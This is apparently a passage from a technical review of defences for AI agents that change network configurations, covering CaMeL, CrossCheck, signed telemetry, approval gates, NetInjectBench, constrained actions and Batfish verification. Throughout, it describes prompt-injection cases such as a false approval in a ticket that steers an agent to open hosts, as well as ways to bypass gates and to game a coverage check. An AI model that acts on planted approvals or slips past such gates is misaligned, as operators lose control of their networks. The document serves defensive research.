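1. An engineer asks the agent to block the address named in the ticket from the web server. The planning model sees this request but not the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, extracts one address, and adds a rule denying that address.
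2. Software runs the program. When it needs the address, it gives the ticket to a second model, which has no tools and can return only a value of the required type.
3. The software labels the address with its source and with limits on where it may go. Anything computed from the address inherits the labels.
4. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with rules set by the operator, and it refuses the call or asks a person if they conflict.

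The false approval for 198.51.100.0/24 can't produce line 15, because the program contains no step that permits anyone. The planning model never reads the comment, so the comment's wording makes no difference.

An attacker can still influence the value. The comment might cause the second model to return 192.0.2.10, an administrator's address, and the program would then block the administrator. The labels are meant to handle this case by showing that the address came from a ticket that outsiders can edit, so the operator's rules can require an engineer to confirm it. The labels don't help if the rules allow any address from any ticket.

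On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended agent completed 84%. (The first version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL.) By the later figures, the defence reduced task completion by seven percentage points, or about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended agent could do. That loss seems acceptable for an agent with access to a firewall. However, the guarantees depend on the software being correct and the operator's rules being sensible. AgentDojo's tasks also involve things like email and banking, so the loss could be quite different for network operations.

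### Diagnosis, where the next step depends on the logs

CaMeL suits a request that already names the change. It is a poor fit for "find out why the website is slow", because nobody can write the whole program before investigating. The agent should examine the database if the web server's log shows database errors, but trace the traffic if R1's counters show a full link. The planning model needs to read this output to choose the next step, and CaMeL hides it.

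One way around this is to write the branches in advance, as in a runbook. The second model reads the log and picks one of a few permitted answers, such as "database error", "full link" or "neither", and each answer leads to a prepared step. Planted text can still lead the agent to the wrong step, but it can't add a new action. With four choices at each of three steps, there are at most 4³ = 64 paths, few enough for an engineer to check them all. The method handles only faults that someone anticipated, which are the ones where an operator least needs a language model.

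Alternatively, the planning model could write a new plan after each result. If it reads the raw log to do so, instructions planted there could steer it again. Giving it only typed values, such as counters and the names of devices in the inventory, would keep most planted instructions out, but the model would also lose the error message that explains the fault. AIOpsShield has the same drawback because it removes visitors' text from logs.

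A more practical compromise might be to let an ordinary agent investigate with read-only tools and report its finding in a fixed form. An engineer would then review the finding and its evidence before making a new request for any change. The agent could still reach the conclusion the attacker intended, as agents usually did in the AIOpsDoom tests, so its finding would deserve no more trust than the log it came from. The system would treat the engineer's request as trusted, but the request would be only as sound as the engineer's review.

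### Comparing independent measurements

CaMeL would label a packet count as coming from R1, but the label doesn't show whether the count is correct. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) compares several measurements of the same traffic to check whether the inputs to a controller that chooses routes across a large network are correct. The controller uses no language model, but like an agent, it depends on reported information. Krentsel and colleagues found that incorrect inputs had caused more than a third of a large cloud provider's major outages over five years.

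In one of these outages, a faulty update caused the software that maps the network to stop waiting for every router to reply. About a third of the available capacity disappeared from the map. The controller correctly calculated the best routes for the smaller network on the map, and real traffic became congested. The existing checks had confirmed only that the map was not empty and that every region had some capacity.

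CrossCheck relies on the fact that traffic leaving one place must arrive somewhere else. For a link from router X to router Y:

traffic sent by X = traffic received by Y

total traffic into a router = total traffic out of it

load expected from reported demand = load measured on the link

These equalities hold only approximately, because routers take their readings at slightly different times and some packets get lost. In the production network, the readings from the two ends of a link were within 4% of each other on 95% of links.

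A counter can also be wrong, so CrossCheck first estimates the true load on each link by a vote. It uses the counters at both ends, the load expected from reported demand, and estimates worked out from neighbouring links. Suppose a router receives 100, 40 and 60 units of traffic on three links and sends 50 and 70 units out on two others. The remaining outgoing link should carry

(100 + 40 + 60) − (50 + 70) = 80

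If that link's counter reads zero, the estimate of 80 is a vote against that reading. CrossCheck repeats the vote across the network, and each time it finalizes the value of the link whose value is most certain.

CrossCheck then compares the settled loads with the loads expected from reported demand. A broken counter makes the two disagree on a few nearby links, whereas a false demand figure makes them disagree along the traffic's whole path. In the production network, CrossCheck accepted the inputs if the two loads agreed to within about 5.6% on more than 71.4% of links. Krentsel and colleagues derived both thresholds from two weeks of normal operation.

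CrossCheck ran for four weeks beside the live controller but could not affect it. It raised no false alarms and caught the one incorrect input known to have occurred, a software bug that doubled the reported demand. Engineers had taken up to three days to notice the bug. In simulations that removed part of the reported demand, CrossCheck detected every error of 5% or more and 74% of errors between 2% and 3%. It raised no false alarms until more than 30% of counters wrongly read zero. A check took about ten seconds, which would be a short delay for an agent about to change a router.

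One real incident is too few to establish a detection rate, and the simulated errors were random, whereas an attacker would choose errors that agree with each other. CrossCheck decides whether a link works by a majority of five signals, and the router at each end directly reports only two of them. It would therefore probably catch a single compromised router that reports a healthy link as down, but an attacker who controlled the routers at both ends would control four signals, enough for a majority.

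The forged flood from the administrators' addresses would also pass CrossCheck, which measures traffic volume and not who sent the traffic. An operator therefore has to choose measurements that test the specific belief behind a change. For the flood, that is the web server's record of completed requests.

### What a signed record proves

Someone who can edit stored logs can delete the evidence of an attack or add evidence of a fault that never happened. He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, propose records that reveal such changes. Software on each machine writes events into fixed fields, numbers them and groups them in batches. It then computes a hash of each batch, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the batch changes, and signs it with a secret key. In simplified form:

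hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, recordsₖ),  sₖ = Sign(key, hₖ)

Each fingerprint includes the previous one, so altering or removing an old batch breaks the chain. A collector checks every batch on arrival and regularly stores the latest fingerprint separately, so that no one can delete the newest records unnoticed. The system detected all 500 alterations that He and Yu tried.

Numbered records also let an agent distinguish "no fault occurred" from "the records are missing", at least for events the software was set up to observe. He and Yu asked agents 60 times whether a healthy service had failed during a fault elsewhere. The agents wrongly suspected the service in 26.7% of cases when given conventional logs and measurements, but never when given signed records. Such records could prevent some of the false diagnoses on healthy networks described earlier.

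The design also reduces exposure to planted text by putting error messages and visitors' input in separate storage, which the agent sees only on request. He and Yu planted instructions in request headers and error messages, and ran 50 trials with each kind of record on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The attack succeeded 39 times with plain text logs, 31 times with logs in the widely used OpenTelemetry format, and never with either version of their own system. In 48 of the 50 trials on each version, the agent never opened the separate text. In the other two, it read the text between markers labelling it as untrusted and ignored the instructions. Two trials on each version are very weak evidence that the markers work, especially given how Spotlighting fared against adaptive attackers. The low exposure is more convincing, though it would help less when the agent needs the text to explain a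 fault.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the machine's key signed this exact record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show whether the record is true, because the calculation uses the record and the key but not the network. An intruder who controls R1 can have it sign a report that a healthy link has failed, and the signature will be valid. For this reason, He and Yu exclude compromised machines and stolen keys from their guarantees.

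A signed record can also be accurate and still mislead. During the forged flood, R1 could sign an accurate count of the packets that carried the administrators' addresses, but the count would not show who had sent them. Similarly, a signature on the ticket comment would prove which account posted the claim about 198.51.100.0/24, but not that the security team had approved anything.

Knowing where records come from makes comparing them more useful. If R1 and the web server sign their own records, an attacker who breaks into the log store can't forge matching records from both. Signatures could also help an agent recognise its own earlier guess when that guess reappears in a ticket or in shared memory, provided each copy keeps a link to the original record.

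## Separating the proposal from its execution

An agent that acts on the false approval in its ticket will draft line 15, and an agent that reasons incorrectly about access lists may draft Error B with no attacker involved. Neither draft harms R1 unless something applies it. Help Net Security describes a design based on this fact, called the propose-commit split, in which the language model may reason, gather evidence and draft a change but can't execute one. A gate, separate software outside the model's control, checks every draft before it can reach the network.

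### Credentials that bypass the gate

For the ticket about 203.0.113.7, the split needs three programs. The agent reads EDGE-IN through a read-only account and drafts a change. The gate checks the draft. If the draft passes, the executor, a small program with the only credential for changing R1, applies exactly the text that the gate checked.

This protects R1 only if the agent has no other way to change it, and some ways are easy to overlook. A "diagnostic" tool may forward any command to R1 through an engineer's account. A script or configuration backup that the agent can read may contain a password. A controller that accepts the agent's calls may have its own credentials for R1. An agent that can open tickets might also be able to mark a change as approved, if the same ticket-system account allows both. An operator can find some of these gaps by logging in with the agent's credentials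 and trying to add a harmless line to EDGE-IN, which R1 should reject.

Every new tool can give an agent a way around the gate. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running general-purpose agents that sends every proposed action through one permission system, including actions from plug-ins, outside tool servers and helper agents. The paper doesn't claim formal safety guarantees, but the same principle applies to networks. If a helper agent holds its own credential for R1, the main agent can bypass the gate by asking the helper to act on R1.

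An approved draft can also become outdated before it runs. Suppose that after the gate passes the draft, a colleague renumbers EDGE-IN so that the web server's permit rule moves from line 10 to line 3. The new line 5 would then block nothing. To prevent this, the gate could store a fingerprint of EDGE-IN with each approval, and the executor could stop if the list has changed.

### The conditions for a change

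Bilal and colleagues write the gate as a function with two possible results:

gₖ(a, E, Π, I) ∈ {0, 1}

Here a is the proposed action, E the evidence behind it, Π the operator's policy, I the set of invariants (properties the network must always have) and k the agent's level of autonomy. The gate returns 1, which lets the change run, only if all of these conditions hold:

- The policy permits the action. R1's policy might allow changes to EDGE-IN only during a maintenance window and with an approved change request.
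- The network will still satisfy its invariants after the change. One invariant for R1 is that outside addresses other than 192.0.2.0/24 can never reach 10.20.0.11, which line 15 would violate.
- The required evidence is present and intact. E lists each tool call the agent made and the result, so the gate can confirm that the agent read the current version of EDGE-IN. The software that runs the tools has to write this list, because a model could invent an entry.
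- The action meets any further conditions for level k, such as a person's approval.

Even a perfect gate covers only the policies and invariants that someone has written down. Bilal and colleagues note that a gate can't guarantee safety if the evidence is stale, the checking software has a fault or a device fails to carry out a command properly.

For network changes, they suggest that the gate should also reject any draft whose risk score exceeds a threshold:

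Risk(Δ) = α × Blast(Δ) + β × Novelty(Δ) + γ × (1 − Coverage(Δ))

Δ is the draft change. Blast estimates how much of the network the change could affect, Novelty measures how far it departs from changes known to be safe, and Coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the settings the change touches. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ and sets a threshold for each level of autonomy.

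Adding blast radius, novelty and missing test coverage into one score can let a far-reaching change through while blocking one that affects much less of the network. Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1, every weight is 1 and the threshold is also 1. A routine-looking change with full test coverage that could affect 90% of the network scores 0.9 and passes. A new one-line rule for EDGE-IN, with a blast radius of 0.1, novelty of 0.5 and test coverage of 0.5, scores 1.1 and fails. Rogers' scoring algorithm similarly underrated a dangerous change. A separate limit on blast radius would prevent low scores on the other two terms from offsetting a high one.

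### Levels of autonomy

Bilal and colleagues define four levels of autonomy by what an agent is allowed to do, regardless of which model it uses. Each level requires more safeguards than the one before.

| Level | What the agent may do | Main safeguards | Systems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summarise, suggest queries | Source citations, removal of sensitive data | 1 |
| Analyst | Run diagnostic queries | Full record of queries, rules for when to stop and call a person | 7 |
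| Planner-executor | Draft changes and apply them through a few approved tools | Policy and invariant checks, staged rollout, rollback plan | 5 |
| Closed loop | Monitor and repair continuously within narrow limits | Automatic rollback, constant monitoring, regular audits | 0 |

The final column gives counts for the 13 evaluated systems from the first section. There is less evidence for systems with more authority. Only one planner-executor had been evaluated outside a controlled setting, and no system demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent checks. Bilal and colleagues call this the capability-assurance gap.

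Much of the case for safeguards at the higher levels comes from research on other kinds of system. Only 28 of the survey's 185 sources evaluated a language-model component on operational work. Many of the others cover tools such as configuration checkers, which have long been used in networking but not necessarily on changes supplied by an agent. The gap is also a qualitative judgement based on small counts, and no second reviewer independently repeated the screening and classification of sources. Still, it would take many missed studies to reverse the pattern.

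### An approved change on R1

A simple gate can compare each draft with an approved change record. The record for the EDGE-IN ticket might look like this:

| Field | Approved value |
|---|---|
| Change request | CR-1042 |
| Status | Approved |
| Maintenance window | 22:00 to 23:00 |
| Tool | Apply a configuration change |
| Device | R1 |
| Patch | In EDGE-IN, add `5 deny ip host 203.0.113.7 host 10.20.0.10` |

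These fields are trusted metadata, so they belong in a system that neither the agent nor anyone who comments on tickets can edit. If the false approval leads the agent to draft lines 5 and 15 together, the gate rejects the draft because it differs from the approved patch. The gate never reads the comment, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker. The same comparison would catch the misspelled list name EDGE_IN and Error A, where the deny rule has no position number.

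If an engineer writes the approved patch before the agent starts, the agent has little left to do but copy it. An operator who wants to save time will more likely have the agent draft the patch and an engineer approve it. The gate then guarantees that R1 receives the patch the engineer approved, but it doesn't check whether the engineer was right to approve it.

### The NetInjectBench experiment

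Shayoni and colleagues tested a gate of this kind in NetInjectBench, which has 130 scenarios. Forty are ordinary jobs with no attack, such as investigating packet loss. Another 40 contain weak attacks, which bluntly order the agent to ignore the rules, and 40 contain strong attacks, which falsely claim authority. In the last ten, a trusted record approves a configuration change and the agent should apply it, so a defence that blocks everything fails them.

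Each scenario tests one decision. The model receives an operator's task, a piece of operational text and the six mock tools described in the first section, then chooses one tool call. Shayoni and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters and run on local hardware. The 80 attacks and three models make 240 attack cases. The main measures are:

unsafe tool-action rate = unsafe actions executed / completed cases

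useful action rate = useful actions executed / completed cases

overblocking rate = safe and useful proposals blocked / completed cases

An unsafe action is usually a configuration change without verified approval, but in some scenarios it is a topology query that would expose the network's internal structure. If a defence replaces the model's chosen action, the replacement determines the score.

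Three of the seven settings change only the prompt. One adds safety instructions telling the model that operational text is untrusted and that changes need trusted approval. The other two use Self-Reminder and Spotlighting, described in the previous section. In the two-pass setting, the model judges its own proposed call without seeing the operational text again. A blanket ban blocks the configuration tool. The policy gate allows a change only if the record shows an approved status, an open maintenance window, a change request number and a matching tool, device and patch.

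| Setting | Unsafe, weak attacks | Unsafe, strong attacks | Unsafe, all attacks | Useful, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 16.7% |
| Safety instructions | 13.4% | 37.8% | 25.6% | 72.7% |
| Self-Reminder | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% | 75.0% |
| Spotlighting | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% | 77.5% |
| Two-pass judge | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 84.6% |
| Blanket ban | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 94.2% |
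| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.2% |

How well the safety prompts worked depended heavily on the model. With Spotlighting, Llama3.1-8B acted unsafely in 1.25% of attack cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 48.75%. An operator who tests a safety prompt on one model therefore can't assume it will work on another.

The blanket ban blocked all 30 approved cases (ten scenarios on three models), an overblocking rate of 100%. The policy gate and the undefended agent both allowed all 30. The ban cannot distinguish an approved change from a malicious one because both use the same tool. On R1, it would block line 5, which the ticket requires, as well as line 15.

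The ban also missed some unsafe actions. The undefended agents took 198 unsafe actions: 186 configuration changes and 12 topology queries. The ban stopped all the changes but allowed the queries, which account for its entire 5% unsafe rate.

### Why the policy gate scored zero

The gate blocked 82.5% of the models' proposals, the same share that were unsafe without a defence, so the models were no harder to fool. Bilal and colleagues recommend reporting attempted and executed violations separately, which would make this clear. An operator who sees only that no violations were executed might not realise that the agent keeps attempting them.

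The zero result for configuration changes follows from the test's design. The gate blocks any change without a matching approval in the trusted record, and none of the attack scenarios had one. A correctly written gate therefore had to block every attempt, regardless of the model or the attacker's wording. Topology queries need a different rule because they involve no patch to compare. Shayoni and colleagues report that the gate also enforces limits on sensitive reads, but they say little about what those limits are.

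A separate test checked the gate's logic without a language model. The gate allowed ten valid changes and blocked 90 altered versions with errors such as the wrong device, the wrong patch or an expired maintenance window. The false approval for 198.51.100.0/24 resembles the wrong-patch cases, since a genuine change request exists but the draft contains something extra.

Shayoni and colleagues put the upper end of the 95% confidence range for the gate's unsafe rate at 1.58%. When no failures occur in n cases, their method gives

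upper limit = 1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

With n = 240, the limit is 1.58%. But the 240 cases are 80 attacks, each repeated on three models, and counting each attack once raises the limit to 4.6%. Neither number covers the failures that matter most, such as when an attacker alters the approval record, an engineer enters the wrong patch, or the record is out of date. Shayoni and colleagues assume that no one tampers with the record, and say that the gate can make wrong decisions if the record is stale or incorrect.

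The useful action rate of 99.2% also relies on a generous count. When the gate blocks a call, it runs a harmless tool instead, fetching logs if that is available. The undefended agents took 40 useful actions, and the gate replaced 198 unsafe ones. Together these are 238 of 240, or 99.2%, so every replacement must have counted as useful. Fetching logs is a sensible way to begin an investigation, but an engineer would still have to complete the task.

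Each test ends after one tool call, so it leaves out much of what could happen on a real network. An agent could fetch logs safely, read planted text in them and write a harmful draft ten steps later. After a refusal, it might split the change into smaller pieces, try another tool or ask an engineer to approve the draft. The attacks also did not adapt to the defences, and an attacker who adapted to Spotlighting would probably do much better than 18.3%. Newer models might resist these same attacks better, which would change the figures for the prompt defences more than the gate's figure, which is already zero.

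### Fixed actions and templates

Another way to limit an agent is to let it choose only from a short list of actions. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) applies this to security software that collects alerts from many computers and can respond to attacks. The agent can choose from six actions: block an address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a custom script built from a template. It names an action and a target, such as "block 203.0.113.7", and never writes a command.

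Other software turns the choice into a command by filling in a fixed template. It checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right form; for example, a block action needs a valid IP address. It also checks that the finished command runs a permitted program and contains no characters that could start another command.

A template for R1 might read "in EDGE-IN, add line 5, deny [address] to 10.20.0.10". An agent limited to this template could not produce line 15, because the template can only deny traffic. It also could not make Error A or Error B, because the template fixes the list and the position. The agent could still choose the wrong address. In the forged flood, an attacker could persuade it to block an administrator at 192.0.2.10, which is a valid address. A list of addresses that the agent may never block would help.

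Koutidis and colleagues ran three simulated attacks against their system. From 54 alerts, the agent proposed 41 actions:

- For password guessing, it proposed 36 blocks, all against the right address.
- For a remote command session opened by an intruder, it correctly proposed stopping a process but named the wrong target.
- For a stolen account, it proposed blocking the attacker's address four times and never proposed disabling the account.

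Koutidis and colleagues say the target check would have rejected the wrong process. The test didn't show this, because the system held all 41 actions for manual approval and carried out none. In the stolen-account case, every proposal was on the list but none was the expected response, which shows a limit of the method.

They also put a filter in front of the model and tested it on 200 hostile texts hidden in log entries. Without the filter, the model recognised 25.0% of them, and with it the system caught 94.5%. The filter wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless entries. Its extra model calls raised the median delay from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Using a smaller model to decide which entries needed the full filter cut the delay to 0.18 seconds, but the system then caught only 58.0% of the hostile texts. A delay of 14 seconds hardly matters if a person has to approve the action. The hostile texts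 came from public collections and simple alterations of them, and the test did not include an attacker who adapted to the filter.

A short list suits emergencies, when the right response is usually to block or isolate something, but it suits general network work less well. The partner's request for port 8443 would need a new template, and so would most other unusual tickets. Koutidis and colleagues accept that repairs such as patching software or restoring a configuration need a longer list or human approval. However, each added template gives a misled agent more options.

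### Narrow, short-lived credentials

R1 itself can enforce some limits through account permissions. Cui and colleagues propose registering each agent as a separate user under NACM, the access-control system for NETCONF. The operator then decides which parts of the configuration each agent may create, read, update or delete. R1 would also record each change under the agent's name instead of an engineer's.

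Suppose the account for access-list work may edit EDGE-IN but not interfaces. NACM would then block error B, because attaching BLOCK-WEB requires changing an interface, but it would allow line 15, which only edits EDGE-IN. NACM governs NETCONF and its web-based relative RESTCONF, not ordinary command-line sessions, so the agent could bypass these limits if it can also log in to R1's command line.

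In a propose-commit design, these limits apply to the executor, which has the write credential. The operator can narrow them further by issuing a new credential for each approved change, valid only for R1 and only until the maintenance window closes. If the credential leaks into a log or an agent's memory, it will soon stop working. Expiry doesn't prevent a bad command from being sent while the credential is valid, and the damage can be quick. The core of Rogers' network began to fail within two minutes.

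### A second language model as judge

*InfrastructureSentinel*, by Kumar, Tripathy and colleagues, uses a second language model to judge the agent. The judge examines the user's message, the agent's plan and each tool call just before it runs, then reviews the result. Operators write its policies in plain English, such as a rule that only a senior administrator may remove more than five virtual machines at once. People who can't program can therefore set the rules, and the judge can consider context such as the time of day or whether a server is already overloaded.

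Kumar and colleagues, who work at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, compared their system with an agent that had no guard and with a single model that screened incoming requests. The figures are shares of attacks detected:

| Attack | No guard | Single filter | InfrastructureSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 5% | 60% | Over 90% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 2% | 25% | Over 85% |
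| Malicious tools | 10% | 15% | Over 88% |
| Command injection | 15% | 50% | Over 76% |
| Breaking a rule that depends on context | 0% | 20% | Over 50% |

Checking at four points appears to work much better than checking once, but the results are hard to assess. Kumar and colleagues give only lower limits for their own system, and they don't report the number of test cases or name the model used as the judge. They put false alarms at under 10%, so the system could still flag nearly one in ten legitimate requests.

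The weakest result is for rules that depend on context, the kind that govern network changes. Ordinary software can check most such rules exactly, for example by comparing the time with a maintenance window or counting virtual machines. A language model is more useful where the rule is vague, such as "avoid disruptive changes during major customer events".

An attacker may also be able to fool the judge, especially if it reads the same planted text as the agent. The two-pass judge in NetInjectBench did not read that text, but it still let 28.75% of Qwen2.5-7B's attack cases end in an unsafe action. It had no access to the approval record, so it could only estimate whether a change seemed reasonable. Shayoni and colleagues did not test it on approved changes, so it might have blocked some of those too. A judge is probably most useful as an extra check that can block a change but can't approve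 one.

### Human approval

People know things that no measurement or document records. Cui and colleagues mention planned maintenance, exceptions for particular customers and how much risk an organisation will accept. An engineer might recognise 203.0.113.7 as an important partner's address and call the partner before blocking it. The Cui draft therefore makes human approval the final authority for high-impact changes. Software first checks the syntax and the agent's permissions. The engineer then considers whether the change meets its purpose, whether the data is current and how much of the network is affected, before approving, modifying, rejecting or deferring the change.

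Approval might have prevented real damage. Cyera estimates that it would have stopped most of the incidents in its review, but this assumes that the reviewers would have noticed the problems, which is hard to test after the fact.

There is little direct research on how well people review agents' changes. None of the 28 language-model studies surveyed by Bilal and colleagues was mainly a long-term study of human operators. Cui and colleagues treat automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, as an open question. They also ask how to make review more than a formality.

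The evidence on approval fatigue is indirect. Koutidis and colleagues cite field studies in which false alarms take up much of security analysts' time, and Cisco's survey suggests that many network alerts go uninvestigated. Alerts differ from approval requests, but the same staff may handle both. Harmful drafts may also be rare. If a network changes once an hour and one draft in 500 is harmful, reviewers will see a harmful draft about every three weeks. By then they will have approved hundreds of good ones and may be reading less carefully. Requiring approval only for high-impact changes would reduce the load, provided the system classifies changes correctly.

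The agent's explanation can also mislead a reviewer. The agents in the AIOpsDoom experiments usually presented the attacker's repair as their own, though the experiments did not measure how often people would have approved it. Cui and colleagues want each draft to include a reason, a confidence score and a forecast of what will happen without the change. If the agent has accepted an attacker's story, all three may support that story. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that confidence scores are not enough.

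Bilal and colleagues propose that the engineer review a fixed set of items instead of a conversation with the agent. For EDGE-IN, these would be the exact patch, the conditions it depends on, the check results, the staged rollout plan, the rollback steps, and links to the evidence. Software other than the model can supply most of the items besides the patch and the plans. A reviewer who reads the patch for the false approval will see a line that opens every host behind R1 to 198.51.100.0/24, however well the agent explains it.

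Error B is harder to spot. Its patch creates a list that denies 203.0.113.7, as specified in the ticket, and attaches the list to R1's interface. R1's default denial then cuts off customers and administrators, but that rule appears nowhere in the patch, so a tired engineer could easily approve it. The gate would then let the change through unless it also checked the invariants, because the change is approved, the maintenance window is open and the patch matches the record exactly.

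## Checking a change against a model of the network

A program called a network verifier can catch Error B before R1 receives the patch. It uses copies of the configurations to calculate how the changed network would handle every possible packet, without sending any traffic.

### From configuration files to forwarding

Batfish, a widely used verifier, began as a research project that Fogel, Fung and colleagues described in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (2015). Some earlier tools searched configuration files for known mistakes, such as a routing session set up at only one end, but couldn't work out where packets would go. Others analysed forwarding tables copied from a running network, so they could find a mistake only after it had gone live. Batfish calculates the forwarding tables that a proposed configuration would produce, and then analyses those. It works in four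 steps:

1. It reads the configurations of all the routers and translates them into one format that doesn't depend on the vendor.
2. It simulates the routing protocols until the routes stop changing. The operator specifies which links are up and which routes neighbouring networks announce. The result is a forwarding table for every router.
3. It checks a property that the operator has chosen. Either the property holds, or Batfish returns a counterexample, which is a specific packet and the place where it starts.
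4. It follows that packet through the model and reports the route or access-list line responsible.

Because the operator sets the state of the links in the second step, Batfish can also check failures that haven't happened yet. Fogel and colleagues give an example adapted from a real university network. Two routers connect to the same customer, but the filter on one of them omits a block of the customer's addresses. If the other router fails, that block goes offline. A test on the live network would find nothing wrong while the other router was working. When the researchers ran Batfish on two university networks, the operators confirmed that most of the violations it found were real errors.

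### Checking every packet at once

A ping tests one packet at a time. An access list can distinguish packets by source address (32 bits), destination address (32), protocol (8) and two port numbers (16 each). That makes 104 bits, or about 2 × 10³¹ possible combinations, which is far too many to send, so a verifier works with sets of packets instead.

Let M₅, M₁₀ and M₂₀ be the sets of packets that match the conditions in lines 5, 10 and 20 of the correctly edited EDGE-IN. R1 applies the first matching line, so line 10 permits only the packets that line 5 hasn't already denied. Line 20 concerns a different host, so it doesn't overlap with the other two. The set of packets that R1 lets in is therefore

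P = (M₁₀ ∖ M₅) ∪ M₂₀

where ∖ means "except those in". To check the block, the verifier looks for packets that are in P and also go from 203.0.113.7 to the web server. Those packets make up M₅, and P contains none of them, which proves the block works for every port and protocol.

In Error A, the deny rule comes last, so P = M₁₀ ∪ M₂₀. This set still includes 65,536 kinds of packet from 203.0.113.7 to port 443, one for each source port. Any of them is a counterexample. On a larger network, the verifier repeats the calculation at each router, using the packets that leave one router as the input to the next.

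Batfish stores these sets as binary decision diagrams, graphs that test one bit of the packet header at a time. M₁₀ contains 2⁴⁸ packets, but its diagram tests only the 56 bits that line 10 specifies. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the current version calculates forwarding tables about a thousand times faster than the original and analyses networks of thousands of devices within minutes. That is fast enough to check each change on a network that changes about once an hour.

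### Four common properties

Bilal and colleagues define four properties that operators often need. They write x for the state of the network, s for the source of traffic, t for its destination and c for a class of traffic, such as web requests from customers. Pathₓ(s, c) is the sequence of devices that traffic of class c from s passes through when the network is in state x.

| Property | Notation | Meaning |
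|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Reachₓ(s, t, c) | Pathₓ(s, c) ends at t, with no drop or loop on the way |
| Isolation | Isolateₓ(s, t, c) ≡ ¬Reachₓ(s, t, c) | The traffic never arrives at t |
| Waypointing | Waypointₓ(s, t, w, c) ≡ Reachₓ(s, t, c) ∧ w ∈ Pathₓ(s, c) | The traffic arrives, and passes through device w, such as a firewall |
| Loop freedom | LoopFreeₓ(s, c) | No device appears twice in Pathₓ(s, c) |

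These definitions work only if the network treats every packet in c the same way. If some packets arrive and others don't, the class is neither fully reachable nor isolated. The verifier has to split such a class into smaller ones before it applies the definitions.

Plain English causes similar trouble. Brown and colleagues point out that "set A of hosts should reach set B" has at least four readings. It could require every host in A to reach every host in B, or at least one host in A to reach at least one in B. An engineer who means the first but enters the second could see the check pass while most customers are offline.

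### Three invariants for R1

The three requirements used earlier to score changes to EDGE-IN can serve as invariants. Customers are every outside address except 203.0.113.7, and administrators are the addresses in 192.0.2.0/24. With the internet as the starting point, the invariants are:

Reachₓ(internet, 10.20.0.10, customers on port 443)

Reachₓ(internet, 10.20.0.11, administrators on port 22)

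Isolateₓ(internet, 10.20.0.10, traffic from 203.0.113.7)

A verifier would return these results for the versions of EDGE-IN discussed so far:

| Change | Customers reach the web server | Administrators reach the management host | 203.0.113.7 is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Line 5, as approved | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Error A | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Error B | Fails | Fails | Holds |
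| Lines 5 and 15 | Holds | Holds | Holds |

For Error A, the counterexample is a packet from 203.0.113.7 that line 10 permits. For Error B, one counterexample is a login attempt from 192.0.2.10 that BLOCK-WEB drops by the default denial at its end. These counterexamples give the reviewing engineer the information missing from the patch.

The change with line 15 passes all three checks because a verifier proves only the invariants someone has written, and nobody wrote one that forbids this change.

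The invariant in the earlier gate example, that no outside address except the administrators' can reach the management host, would catch line 15 but miss a similar line that opened another host. A broader invariant would forbid all outside traffic except web requests and the administrators' logins, but the operator would have to update it for each new service, such as the partner's access to port 8443. If a ticket could be read two ways, its author would still have to say which meaning they intended.

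### Where the invariants come from

Few operators have a formal list of what their network must do. Cornetto, a repair benchmark by Protogeros and colleagues, therefore uses software to infer the properties that hold in a healthy network and treats them as the specification. Its networks have about 12,700 such properties on average and up to 598,000, far more than anyone could write by hand. The benchmark's faults change very few configuration lines, but some alter almost half of a network's properties, so the length of a patch is a poor guide to its effect.

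The same method could catch line 15 without anyone foreseeing the attack. Before the change, 198.51.100.0/24 can't reach the management host, so software would record that as a property, and line 15 would violate it. Cornetto's properties describe traffic from a router to a block of addresses, so checking R1 would require properties that also distinguish source addresses and ports.

The software would also flag line 5, since 203.0.113.7 could reach the web server before the change. An engineer would have to decide which differences are intended. The approved change only removes 203.0.113.7's access to the web server, while line 15 also gives 256 addresses access to everything. A list of one or two differences may be easier to review than the patch itself, but a change to a route filter could produce thousands of entries. Extracted properties also preserve old mistakes. If R1 already had an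 unwanted opening, the software would record it as something to protect.

Too many warnings can make a verifier hard to use. Brown and colleagues describe checks that fail on correctly configured networks because of packets nobody cares about. For example, a check that a host can reach a service may fail because a switch correctly drops packets with a forged source address. The engineer then has to find the real problem among many such reports and might miss it.

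### Whether the checks test the changed lines

The survey's risk score, described in the previous section, rises when tests cover little of a change. Bilal and colleagues include coverage in the score because a large set of tests may still miss the edited lines. They recommend giving the agent less autonomy when coverage of those lines is low.

A simple measure of coverage is

Coverage = changed lines that at least one check exercises / all changed lines

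When an agent adds lines 5 and 15 together, the three invariants exercise line 5, because it blocks 203.0.113.7, but not line 15. Web requests from 198.51.100.0/24 match line 10 first, and none of the other traffic in the invariants matches line 15. Coverage is therefore 1/2, which, with a weight of 1, adds 0.5 to the risk score even though all the invariants hold.

An attacker can easily defeat this warning by placing the rule at position 7 instead of 15. Web requests from 198.51.100.0/24 then match it before they reach line 10, so the check on customers' access exercises the rule and coverage rises to 100%. All three invariants still hold, and the opening is as large as before. A better measure would be how much of the traffic that a line affects is examined by the checks. The rule at position 7 admits traffic to every host and port behind R1, but the checks examine only web requests.

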